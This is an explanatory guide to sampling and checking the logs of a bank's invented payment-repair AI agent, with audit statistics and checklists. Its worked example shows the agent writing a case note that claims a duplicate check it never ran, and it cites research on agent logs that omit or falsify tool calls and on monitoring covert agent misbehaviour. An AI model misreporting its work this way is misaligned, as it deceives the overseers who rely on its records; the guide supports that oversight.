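Before drawing a sample, the bank has to decide whether each item is an action, a run, a customer case or a batch, and reviewers will miss some information whichever it chooses.

Reviewers can check a single tool call quickly, but if they sample calls individually, they can't find steps the agent skipped, because a skipped step leaves no call to sample. They also can't tell whether the agent screened a payment before or after correcting it.

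A whole run suits a checklist best because it shows the order of the steps and the gaps between them. But it doesn't show problems that involve more than one run. Suppose two runs pick up the same payment at the same moment. Each searches for duplicates, finds none and releases the payment. Both logs look fine, but the bank has paid twice. A log can also miss work passed between agents. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's request to an outside service but not that another agent had delegated the task.

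A customer case contains every run, message and staff action that concerns one customer's problem. It would reveal the double payment, but it mixes the agent's work with staff work, and its deviation rate cannot be compared with a rate per run. If 1% of runs contain a deviation and the deviations are independent, a case with ten runs has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one.

A batch is a group of items that someone handles or approves together. Reviewing batches suits reconciliations, and it can reveal that a manager approved fifty payments in ten seconds. But a batch total can be correct even when individual items are wrong, for example when one payment is $500 too high and another is $500 too low.

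For the invented bank, the run is the best unit. Each log should also include the payment's reference number, so that a program can search the whole month's logs for payments that went through more than one run.

### Checking that no runs are missing

A random sample can represent only the runs that have logs. The US auditing standard on sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, similarly explains that an auditor can't find items omitted from the accounts by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to select from a source that includes the omitted items.

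Agent logs can have gaps. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents. In every one, the software that ran the agent was also the only writer of the log. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, the log left out tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs suggested a gap.

Careful reading helps only a little. When Dai and colleagues altered some logs, each in one place, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Three-person panels, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. A hash chain, a series of linked codes, can show that nobody has changed a log since the software wrote it, but not that the log was accurate when written. The researchers made one program write false logs in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed the check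 every time.

Comparing the log with a second record, written outside the software that ran the agent, worked much better. In one test it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The runs were short coding tasks, and the researchers had to build the second record themselves. A bank already has a second record of its most important action, releasing payments, because its payment ledger lists every release.

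Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. In an invented example, the agent's logs for the month show 11,400 releases, plus 600 runs in which it handed the payment to a person. The ledger shows 11,405 releases under the agent's login. A program compares reference numbers, amounts and accounts, and matches 11,397 releases. That leaves eight only in the ledger and three only in the logs. Comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of five.

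The eight ledger entries are payments that left the bank but have no log. Zhao describes a similar case in which a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The log might have lost an entry, the agent might have acted outside its logged path, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the unlogged email. The bank should do the same, and add to the population any of the eight payments that turn out to be the agent's work. Eight in 11,405 is a tiny share, but these runs may not be typical, because software that crashes halfway through a run could lose the logs that a reviewer most needs.

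The three log entries without a match may mean that customers are still waiting for their money. They may also have an innocent explanation. A release made just before midnight on the last day of the month may appear in the next month's ledger, or the payment system may have accepted the request and rejected it later. If neither happened, the log contains a release that never took place.

The bank can't use the ledger to confirm the 600 runs that ended without a release. It can check those against the queue of stopped payments, since every payment the queue assigned to the agent should have a log. The ledger also doesn't show whether the agent searched for duplicates or screened a name. To check that, the bank needs the request records of the search and screening services, and it should keep them where the agent can't edit them. Even a perfect match between the logs and these records doesn't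 rule out an action that bypassed both.

A program can do this matching for the entire month, so there is no reason to do it on a sample. The bank should finish it before selecting any runs to read.

### Writing items that a reviewer can mark

The bank's written procedure for staff is a good starting point for the checklist, but parts of it will be too vague. For example, two reviewers could disagree about whether almost any run met the item "check the payment details carefully before release".

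*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a useful method for turning a policy into a checklist. The method first separates the tools that change something from those that only read. For each tool that changes something, it lists what must be true beforehand and where the proof would be. A second pass compares the list with the original policy to find omissions and unnecessary requirements. Language models did all of this in the paper, but bank staff could follow the same steps. The invented agent makes changes mainly with two tools, one that edits a payment and one that releases it, so most of the checklist covers what has to happen before either is used.

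Each checklist item needs a condition for when it applies, the evidence that shows the check was done, any required order, and a rule for "not applicable". For example, sanctions screening compares the parties to a payment with official lists of people and organisations that the bank may not pay. The bank screened the original payment, but a corrected name or country could produce a new match, so the item applies when the agent has edited and released a payment. The evidence is a screening request that contains the corrected details and a clear result. Both must come after the last edit and before the release. If the agent released nothing, the item is not applicable.

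#### "Not applicable" and "no evidence"

Reviewers must record a check that doesn't apply separately from one they couldn't perform. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) tells auditors to choose a replacement item when a test doesn't apply to the selected one. If the test does apply but the auditor can't perform it or a suitable alternative, the item counts as a deviation.

If one item on a ten-item checklist doesn't apply to a run, the reviewer keeps the run in the sample but leaves it out of the count for that item. Suppose the bank reads 200 random runs, two of which are payments above $250,000, and one of those two lacks approval. If reviewers counted "not applicable" as a pass, the approval item would score 199 out of 200 instead of one out of two.

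PCAOB, like its Australian counterpart, would ordinarily count missing evidence as a deviation. Zhao objects to reporting a violation when the relevant record is lost, since the step may have taken place. To address both concerns, the bank can mark the item "no evidence" and describe it in the findings as a missing record, but still count it as a deviation when calculating the rate, so that a team can't improve its results by losing logs.

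#### Extra steps

An agent may also take a step that the procedure doesn't mention. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), an agent is allowed only to fetch a catalogue entry directly, but it searches the catalogue first and still gives the right answer. Before anyone marks a run, the process owner should decide whether a step like this matters. For the payment-repair agent, a second address lookup is harmless, but opening another customer's account is not. The checklist shouldn't include an item such as "query the mapping service exactly once", because it would fail every sensible retry.

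#### What a program can check

Many checklist items don't need a human reader. According to *AgentLTL* (2026), a program can check from a log whether the agent called a tool, in what order, how many times and with exactly which values. The bank can apply checks like these to all 12,000 runs.

Other items depend on meaning. No log field shows whether the evidence pointed to York in England rather than York in South Africa, so a person has to judge it, perhaps with help from an automated grader. Some items need both a program and a person. A program can find two payments of $5,000 to the same supplier on the same day, but a person may have to decide whether they are duplicates or payments for two separate invoices.

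### Ten items for the payment-repair agent

This is the invented bank's checklist. An item is not applicable whenever the condition in the second column is false.

| Item | Applies when | Evidence and order | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the original payment | Always | Agent opens the payment before its first edit | Program |
| 2. Open only the records needed | Always | List of every record the agent opened | Program; person for exceptions |
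| 3. Base the correction on a source | Agent edited the payment | Lookup result or customer record that supports the new value, before the edit | Person |
| 4. Change only the faulty fields | Agent edited the payment | Copies from before and after, with the same amount, currency and account | Program |
| 5. Validate the country code | Agent released the payment | Request with the final code and a valid result, after the last edit and before release | Program |
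| 6. Repeat sanctions screening | Agent edited and released the payment | Request with the corrected details and a clear result, after the last edit and before release | Program |
| 7. Check for duplicates | Agent released the payment | Search by account, amount and reference, with its result, before release | Program; person for possible matches |
| 8. Obtain human approval | Agent released $10,000 or more | Approver, time and final payment details, before release; above $250,000, approval of that payment alone | Program |
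| 9. Handle tool errors safely | A tool returned an error or timed out | At most three attempts, then handover to a person; a status check before any second attempt at release | Program |
| 10. Write an accurate case note | Always | A log entry that supports each statement in the note | Person |

Item 8 lets a manager approve payments from $10,000 to $250,000 in a batch, provided the approval lists each one. Zhao accepts batch approval if its scope is clear, partly because it lowers the risk that people approve payments without thinking. The invented bank wants someone to look at each payment above $250,000 separately.

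Item 9 treats releases differently from lookups. The agent can safely retry an address lookup that times out, but if a release times out, the money may already have gone, and a second attempt could send it twice.

Reviewers should also know which items the payment system enforces. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) compares two kinds of cancellation tool. One checks only that a booking exists, so it carries out cancellations that company policy forbids and returns no error. The other also checks the policy, and if the cancellation is forbidden, it returns an error and changes nothing. If the bank's payment system blocks payments that lack fresh screening, an agent that skips item 6 will cause a visible step failure. Otherwise, only a review of the log will reveal the omission.

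### Marking a run

Reviewers need a fixed set of labels, or their results won't add up. A list of procedural faults in *HINTBench* (2026) includes missed checks, wrong order, errors that the agent reported as successes and repeats of completed actions. For the invented bank, six labels are enough:

- *Skipped*: the agent didn't do the step and didn't claim to have done it.
- *Reported but not done*: the agent claimed a step that it never took.
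- *Out of order*: the agent did the step at a point where it no longer served its purpose.
- *Done wrongly*: the agent did the step with wrong or outdated data, or repeated an action that it had already completed.
- *Step failure, handled*: a tool failed, and the agent retried within the limit or handed the payment to a person.
- *Step failure, mishandled*: a tool failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked or kept trying beyond the limit.

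All of these count as deviations except a handled step failure.

Here is a shortened log of one invented run. The payment is for $8,400, the beneficiary's address ends in "York" with no country, and the beneficiary's bank is in Leeds, England.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Open the stopped payment | Country code missing |
| 09:14:04 | Request sanctions screening | No match |
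| 09:14:06 | Look up the address | Timeout |
| 09:14:11 | Look up the address again | York, United Kingdom |
| 09:14:13 | Set the country code to GB | Saved |
| 09:14:15 | Release the payment | Accepted |
| 09:14:17 | Write the case note | "Country added. Screening clear. No duplicates found. Released." |

A reviewer would mark it like this:

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original payment | Pass | Agent opened it first |
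| 2. Records | Pass | Agent opened only this payment |
| 3. Source | Pass | The lookup and the beneficiary's bank both point to the United Kingdom |
| 4. Fields | Pass | Only the country code changed |
| 5. Country code | Deviation: skipped | No validation request |
| 6. Screening | Deviation: out of order | Agent screened nine seconds before the correction |
| 7. Duplicates | Deviation: reported but not done | The note mentions a check, but the log has no search |
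| 8. Approval | Not applicable | Payment under $10,000 |
| 9. Tool errors | Pass; step failure, handled | One timeout, then a successful retry |
| 10. Case note | Deviation: done wrongly | The statement about duplicates has no support |

Item 6 is the easiest to get wrong. The agent requested screening when the payment had no country code, and nobody screened the corrected version. The clear result was genuine, so a reviewer who only looked for a screening entry would pass the item.

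For items 5 and 7, the reviewer should first confirm that the steps are missing from the run and not just from the log. The validation service and the payment database keep their own lists of requests. If neither list shows a request from the agent at that time, the reviewer should keep the marks. If those lists are missing as well, the reviewer should mark the items "no evidence".

The payment still reached the right account. The PCAOB points out that a deviation doesn't necessarily lead to an error in the accounts, since a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper. Agents may often get the procedure wrong even on tasks they can do. In 160 runs of telecom support tasks in *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent of a common design both achieved the right outcome and passed every applicable check only 17.5% of the time. Some of the other runs failed outright, so the figure doesn't measure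 how often a good outcome comes with a bad procedure. The paper's own system, which guides the agent through the workflow, reached 56.2%.

This run counts once in the monthly deviation rate, even though it failed four items. The bank should also record each failed item separately, so that it can see which steps go wrong most often and assign each finding its own severity. It should count timeouts separately too, because a hundred handled timeouts in a month would not change the agent's deviation rate but would be a good reason to look at the mapping service.

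## How many runs to review

The right number of runs depends on what the bank wants to learn. It may want to find at least one case of a fault, so that someone can trace the cause, or to estimate how common deviations are, so that managers can compare the rate with the tolerable deviation rate. A sample large enough to find a fault can be far too small to estimate its rate. If a fault affects 5% of runs, a sample of sixty will very probably include at least one case. But if three of the sixty contain it, the true rate could be anywhere from under 2% to over 12%.

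The calculations below assume a random sample and reviewers who notice every deviation in front of them, which real reviewers do not always manage.

### Finding at least one case

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of all runs. A run drawn at random is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, the probability that all *n* runs are free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case the sample contains at least one faulty run, so:

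detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the invented bank reads 300 runs, it has about a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of runs, because the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. For a fault that affects 0.1% of runs, the chance of missing it is 0.999^300, or 74%, so the bank has only a 26% chance of finding it. In a month of 12,000 runs, that rarer fault would affect 12 payments.

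| Runs read | Fault in 5% of runs | Fault in 1% of runs | Fault in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The bank can also choose a target probability of finding a fault and solve for the number of runs to review: *n* = ln(1 − target) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs with the fault. For a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.1% of runs, it would need to review 2,995 runs from a very large population.

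With 12,000 runs in the month, reviewers need somewhat fewer draws, because they never draw the same run twice and each clean run they remove slightly raises the share of faulty runs among the rest. If 12 of the runs are faulty, the first draw is clean with probability 11,988/12,000, the next with probability 11,987/11,999, and so on. The chance that every draw is clean is the product of these fractions, which falls to 5% after about 2,650 draws. At the invented ten minutes per log, reading that many takes about 440 hours, or nearly three people working full time for the month.

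Population size usually has little effect on how many runs a bank needs to review. For a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of runs, a bank needs to read 299 runs from a very large population, 295 from 12,000 and 264 from 1,200. The PCAOB similarly notes that, in tests of account balances, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This is a good reason not to set the sample as a fixed percentage. Reading 10% of runs would give a bank with 1,200 runs a 72% chance of finding the same fault, but would have a bank with 120,000 runs read about forty times as many as it needs.

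### What a clean sample shows

If reviewers find no deviations in 150 runs, the bank can estimate an upper limit on the true deviation rate, *p*, by solving (1 − *p*)^150 = 0.05. The solution is about 2%, the rate at which a sample of 150 runs would contain no deviations only one time in twenty. A higher rate is possible, but a clean sample would then be even less likely.

A shortcut for this calculation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, is to divide 3 by *n* to get the approximate upper limit. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The rule is accurate enough for samples of more than about 30. A clean sample of 150 gives a limit of 3/150, or 2%, and a clean sample of 300 gives 1%. For 90% confidence the bank can replace the 3 with 2.3, and for 99% with 4.6.

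In the invented month, 2% is 240 runs. "No deviations found" is true of the 150 runs that someone read, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the agent made no mistakes. A better wording is "no deviations in 150 runs; the rate for the month could be as high as about 2%".

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the bank calculated a limit this way every month, the true rate would be above the limit in no more than about 5% of months. The probability that this month's rate is below 2% also depends on what the bank knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%. A clean sample is more reassuring for an agent with a year of good results than for one that received a new model last week.

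### What a sample with findings shows

Now suppose three of the 150 runs contain a deviation. The best estimate of the month's deviation rate is the sample rate, 2%. The upper limit is the rate at which the probability of finding three or fewer deviations in 150 runs is 5%. Auditors usually look up this limit in tables, such as those from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), available in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. For three deviations in 150 runs, the limit is 5.1%.

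A similar calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.5%. The three deviations in the sample are therefore good evidence that the agent makes mistakes, but they only narrow the number of bad runs in the invented month to between roughly 65 and 610.

A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. Each row below has a 2% rate in the sample, and the limits come from the same AICPA tables.

| Runs read | Runs with a deviation | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
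|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 150 | 3 | 5.1% |
| 300 | 6 | 4.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 3.4% |

Reviewing 300 runs instead of 150 doubles the work and lowers the limit by about one percentage point. As a rough rule, halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

The margin of error also affects what managers should conclude when the deviation rate in a sample exceeds the tolerable rate. The invented bank in an earlier example set the tolerable rate at 2% and found eight deviations in 200 runs. If the agent's true rate were exactly 2%, only about one sample in twenty would contain eight or more deviations, so the managers have fairly strong evidence that the agent is over the limit. Five deviations in 200 would also exceed 2%, but more than one sample in three would contain five or more even if the true rate were 2%. With that result, the managers might reasonably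 review more runs before concluding that the agent was over the limit.

A sample that is large enough for the whole population can also be too small for part of it. For example, managers might ask how often the agent's corrections to payments of $10,000 or more rest on a proper source, which reviewers have to judge for themselves. The invented month has 1,000 such payments, so a random sample of 300 from the whole month would include about 25 of them. Even if all 25 were correct, the error rate for that group could be as high as 11.3%. The usual remedy is stratified selection, in which the bank draws a separate sample from each payment band.

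### How auditors choose a sample size

Auditors usually handle questions of this kind with *attribute sampling*, a standard method for testing whether people apply a control, such as a manager's approval of each invoice. Each item either has the attribute or lacks it.

Sample size depends on three inputs. The *tolerable rate* corresponds to the bank's tolerable deviation rate. The *expected rate* is the deviation rate the auditor thinks likely. *Confidence* is the protection against accepting a control whose deviation rate is above the tolerable rate; at 95% confidence, the risk of doing so is 5%. The standards leave much of the choice to the auditor. The UK standard, from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or possibly less when the auditor relies heavily on the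 sample, and 10% or more when other tests support the same conclusion. It mentions a risk of 5% to 10%, which corresponds to 90% to 95% confidence.

If the auditor expects no deviations and will accept none, the required sample follows directly from the detection formula:

| Confidence | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 95% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
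| 99% | 44 | 90 | 459 |

In practice, auditors mostly use the 5% and 10% columns. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms. They typically planned for no deviations, with tolerable rates of 5% to 10% and mostly 90% to 95% confidence, which gives samples of 22 to 59 items. Some public auditors work in the same range. The inspector general's office of the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011) set out a tolerable rate of 5% to 10%, no expected deviations, and 90%, 95% or 99% confidence.

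PCAOB gives an example with a sample size close to the top of the firms' range. With a tolerable rate of 5% and no deviations in 60 items, an auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but the tables in McGraw Hill give an upper limit of 7.7% for one deviation in 60. That is above the tolerable rate, so the control would fail if judged only on this result.

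#### The cost of accepting no deviations

A test that accepts no deviations needs the fewest runs, but it often fails agents that are good enough. Suppose a bank sets a tolerable deviation rate of 2%. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate is below that, the bank needs at least 149 runs with no deviations. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% is comfortably within the limit, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 149 runs without a deviation.

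If the bank reads 400 runs instead, it can accept up to three deviations and still put the upper limit at 2%. The agent then passes about 86% of the time. Auditors allow for some deviations by entering a realistic expected rate at the start, and the sample grows as the expected rate approaches the tolerable one. A bank with a tolerable rate of 2% and an agent whose deviation rate is 1.8% would have to read thousands of runs to show that the agent was acceptable, so it would do better to fix the agent.

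The PCAOB treats wrongly failing a control as mainly a problem of efficiency, since the extra work that follows will usually correct the mistake. Wrongly passing one is more serious, because the auditor may then do too little further work to find the error. The same reasoning applies to an agent, but wrong failures still matter, because managers will soon stop taking failures seriously if a monthly test fails a good agent half the time.

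#### What happens when a test fails

An auditor who finds too many deviations can extend the sample, test another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control is ineffective and check more of the underlying transactions directly. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, two firms said an auditor may double the sample where this seems effective, and accept the control if no more deviations appear. Another firm typically doesn't extend the sample, because it expects to find more deviations.

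Extending a sample once only slightly raises the chance that a bad control passes. Suppose the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and the auditor requires 59 items with no deviations. A control with a deviation rate of exactly 5% then has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor responds to a single deviation by testing another 59 items, which must all be clean, the chance rises to about 5.6%. But every further extension gives the control another chance to pass by luck. A bank should therefore decide before it reads the first run whether it will extend, by how many runs, and what result will end the test.

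The deviation that prompted the extension has to stay in the count. If the first 150 runs contain one deviation and the next 150 contain none, the result is one deviation in 300 runs, with an upper limit of 1.6% on the deviation rate. If the bank reported only the second 150 runs, it would appear to have a clean sample.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, observes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than that it is effective. Ten deviations in the first 30 runs would be enough to act on without reading the other 270 first.

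### Why audit samples are usually too small for agents

A monthly review of 25 or 60 runs, the sample sizes customary in a bank's audit department, would be too small for most agents that act on payments, because those sizes suit an auditor's purpose and rest on assumptions that may not hold for an agent.

The clearest difference is in the tolerable rate. An auditor tests approvals to learn whether the company's accounts are reliable. The PCAOB expects misstatements to be less frequent than the deviations that cause them, so the auditor can accept a control that fails 5% of the time. For the invented bank, 5% is 600 runs a month, some of which may be payments to the wrong person. Lowering the tolerable rate from 5% to 1% at 95% confidence increases the sample from 59 runs to 299.

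Auditors also usually combine a sample with interviews, observation, other controls and direct tests of the accounts. Christensen and colleagues caution that comparing sample sizes between firms is incomplete without that context. One firm reported confidence levels as low as 60% for some tests. At 60% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate, the formula gives a sample of only nine. At a bank, however, sampled review may be the only evidence about payments that raised no alert, in which case nothing else can compensate for a weak sample.

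A third assumption is that the control stayed about the same throughout the period. If it changed, the runs from before and after the change form separate, smaller samples. Suppose the example bank installs a new model for the last week of the month, when the agent handles 3,000 of its 12,000 runs. A random sample of 60 would include about 15 runs from the new version. Even if none of those 15 had deviations, the new version's deviation rate could still be as high as 18%.

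Small samples are still useful. Sixty runs will probably reveal a fault that affects one run in twenty, and a bank with a new agent should want to know about such a fault as early as possible. A tolerable rate of 5% or 10% may also suit an agent that only drafts internal notes, in which case the audit sample sizes fit fairly well. It would be a mistake to use those sample sizes without checking that the tolerable rate behind them suits the agent.

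### Errors that come in groups

If several runs share a cause of error, a reviewer learns less from reading all of them than from reading the same number of unrelated runs. Suppose the example agent handles payments in batches of ten and looks up the country once per batch. One wrong lookup can then cause errors in all ten payments. A reviewer who has read the first payment in a batch already has a good idea of what the other nine contain.

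Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, *ρ*. When *ρ* is 0, a deviation in one run is unrelated to deviations in the rest of its batch. When *ρ* is 1, either every run in a batch deviates or none does.

The effect on the sample comes from the variance, which measures how widely a result would vary from one sample to the next. Write *σ*² for the variance of a single run, counted as 1 if it contains a deviation and 0 if it doesn't. In a batch of *m* unrelated runs, the number of deviations has a variance of *mσ*². If the runs are correlated, each run also shares some of its variation with each of the *m* − 1 others, which adds *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*². The total is *mσ*² multiplied by:

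1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten runs per batch and an invented correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. If the bank reads 30 whole batches, its 300 runs give only as much information as about 107 unrelated runs (300 ÷ 2.8). A clean sample would then give an upper limit of roughly 2.8% instead of 1%. Reviewers would have to read 840 runs, in 84 batches, to match 300 unrelated runs.

A bank can estimate the factor from its own results. Suppose reviewers read 30 batches of ten runs and find nine deviations, a rate of 3%. If the runs were unrelated, the variance in deviations per batch would be 10 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.29. If the nine deviations are in nine different batches, the observed variance is no higher than this, and the results show no sign of grouping. If all nine are in one batch, the variance is 2.7, more than nine times as high, and the 300 runs give only about as much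 information as 32 unrelated runs. One sample with so few deviations gives a very rough estimate, so the bank should repeat the calculation as results accumulate.

The bank can mostly avoid this loss, which comes from reading whole batches, by drawing 300 runs individually and at random from all 12,000. The random draw makes the selections independent even when the agent's errors are not, so the detection formula and the limits hold for that month's runs however tightly the errors cluster. Reading ten payments from one batch may be quicker than reading ten from different batches, but at a factor of 2.8 the time saved would have to be very large to justify reading whole batches.

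Random selection doesn't make a sample of this month's runs a reliable guide to next month's. All 12,000 runs depended on the same model, instructions and mapping service. If the mapping service receives bad data on the first of next month, thousands of runs could go wrong together, and even a perfect sample from this month would have given no warning.

### Whether consistent software needs a smaller sample

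There is a serious argument that agents need less checking than people, because clerks get tired, take holidays and forget steps, while software does the same thing every time. On this view, a handful of runs should be enough to show how an agent behaves.

Auditors accept this reasoning for conventional software. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, in the 2017 edition of the AICPA's sampling guide, explains that computer systems process transactions consistently unless someone changes them. An auditor may therefore test one or a few transactions of each type and separately check the general controls over system changes, access and operation. The PCAOB also allows an auditor to rely on an earlier year's result without repeating the test, if those general controls are effective and the auditor has verified that the program hasn't changed.

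But both texts set conditions, and an agent meets few of them. The AICPA includes tables and parameters among the things that must stay the same. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest correctly only while its table of rates is correct. It considers the approach more suitable when the auditor can match the control to a defined program within a stable application. An agent's decision to repeat a sanctions check depends on the model, the instructions and the text of the payment, so the auditor has no defined piece of code to compare with last year's version.

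An agent may handle the same payment differently from one run to the next. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says that after a coding agent's run looks successful, the available record may not establish whether another run would produce the same result. Similarly, one correct repair is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Suppose, however, that the bank could remove the randomness, so that the agent always treated identical payments the same way. A reviewer who found one mishandled payment could then expect every identical payment to fail as well, but the sample would still have to include one. If the agent always misreads one unusual form of address, and 12 of the month's 12,000 payments use it, a sample of 300 has the same 26% chance of including one as before. Consistency reduces the number of runs needed for each type of payment, but it doesn't help the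 bank find out which types exist. An auditor who tests one transaction of each type needs a list of the types, and nobody can list them with confidence when addresses are free text.

The argument is stronger when the bank wants to judge individual workers. If ten clerks repair payments and the bank wants an error rate for each, it needs ten samples, whereas one sample is enough for a single agent that does all the work under one configuration. For the overall error rate, though, the formula is the same whether people or software made the mistakes.

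The argument also applies to the conventional software around an agent. If the payment system is supposed to block any release of $10,000 or more without approval, a tester can attempt a few prohibited releases and see whether the system stops them. As long as nobody changes the rule, the bank doesn't need to read hundreds of logs to confirm that the system enforces it.

If a program correctly checks a checklist item in all 12,000 logs, that item has no sampling error, so the number of runs to read matters mainly for items that require judgement. Reviewers who leave the other items to the program may need much less than ten minutes per log. At five minutes per log, the 50 hours that the invented bank would have spent on 300 runs would cover 600, raising its chance of finding a fault that affects 0.1% of runs from 26% to 45%.

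## Which runs to review and how often

The hypothetical bank could choose its 300 runs at random, take a set number from each payment band, or pick the runs that look suspicious. Each method would help the bank answer a different question.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a *simple random sample*, every run has the same chance of selection. A program can draw one by giving each of the month's 12,000 runs a random number, sorting the runs by that number and taking the first 300. The bank should keep the numbered list and the program's settings so that internal audit can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced a selected run to hide a problem.

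Taking every 40th run can miss faults that a random sample could catch. If the agent works in batches of ten, every sampled run has the same position in its batch, so a fault that affects only the last payment in each batch might never appear in the sample.

A simple random sample includes each type of run roughly in proportion to how common it is, so only two or three of 300 sampled runs would be payments above $250,000. A *stratified sample* avoids this by drawing at random from each group of runs, or stratum, separately. The bank can form the strata from any feature it knows before anyone reads the log, such as payment size, destination country or whether the run raised an alert.

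A *targeted sample* consists of runs that show signs of risk, such as repeated retries of a tool, an unusual number of opened records or a complaint. Reviewers usually find more faults per hour this way, but the bank can't generalise the results to other runs. In an experiment Jarmak describes, reviewers who saw only the cases flagged by monitoring software caught about 15% more of the bad cases than under blanket review, at the same rate of false alarms. The experiment took place in a test environment for covert misbehaviour by agents, so the gain may not be the same size in payment repair.

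### Why good alerts don't replace a random sample

Even a bank with good alerts needs the random sample to know that they are good. In the earlier example, alerts led staff to 60 faulty runs, and a 1% fault rate among the other runs meant about 117 more. The alerts would have caught only 34% of the faulty runs.

Anti-money-laundering teams have faced this problem for years. Their software raises an alert when a customer's transactions cross a threshold, and investigators normally look only at the alerts. In *below-threshold testing*, they also review a sample of cases just below the threshold. If many of those are suspicious, the threshold is too high. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that US examiners test transactions on both sides of the line.

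U.S. Bank, which had capped the alerts from the six busiest of its 22 detection rules, ran these tests from 2007 to 2012. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the below-threshold transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must file with the authorities. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

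A later lookback, which largely covered six-month periods, found over $318 million in suspicious activity that the bank had failed to report because it suppressed alerts. The bank filed 1,528 reports late. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, assessed a $185 million penalty for these and other violations.

U.S. Bank had also set its software to raise no new alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the activity. A review of just three detection rules concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A bank could make the same mistake with an agent by leaving customers out of the sample because someone had recently reviewed their runs.

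Below-threshold testing is a good precedent for checking unflagged cases, but it is narrower than a random sample. The 50% rate came from transactions just under the limits, where suspicious activity was presumably more common, so U.S. Bank couldn't have assumed the same rate for all its unflagged transactions. Sampling near a threshold also tests only the rules that someone has already written. If the invented agent opens the wrong customer's record and no alert covers that, the run isn't near any threshold and wouldn't be sampled.

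A bank should therefore sample some near misses, such as runs with three retries when the alert triggers at four, and some runs drawn at random from the full set. Jarmak similarly recommends that a sample of unflagged cases include groups where the monitor is likely to fail, so that the sample isn't all easy cases.

### Weighting the results

A stratified sample deliberately reads too many runs from some groups, so the bank has to correct for this before it reports an overall rate. Suppose reviewers at the invented bank read 400 runs and get these results:

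| Payment size | Runs in the month | Runs read | Runs with a deviation | Runs that each one read represents | Estimated deviations in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 11,000 | 200 | 2 | 55 | 110 |
| $10,000 to $250,000 | 900 | 100 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Above $250,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12,000 | 400 | 9 | | 157 |

Nine deviations in 400 runs is 2.25%, but this doesn't estimate the rate for the month, because half of the sample came from the 1,000 larger payments. The reviewers read one in 55 of the small payments, so each deviation found there represents about 55 in the population. A deviation represents nine among the middle payments and only itself among the largest. With these weights, an estimated 157 of the month's 12,000 runs had deviations, or about 1.3%. If the tolerable deviation rate is 2%, the weighted estimate is below it, although the unweighted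 rate is above.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the weighted figure comes from the small payments. Two deviations in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1% at 95% confidence, or about 340 small payments. The largest payments have no sampling error because the reviewers read every one.

Managers should see the rate for each band as well as the overall rate. The middle band's 5% rate is five times as bad as the rate for small payments, but it has little effect on the overall rate because the band has only 900 runs. The overall rate also weights a $500 payment and a $5 million payment equally, so it doesn't measure the share of money at risk.

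A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the month's rate slightly more precisely, but it would include only about three of the largest payments. A bank would usually accept a slightly wider margin of error to learn about the rest of those large payments.

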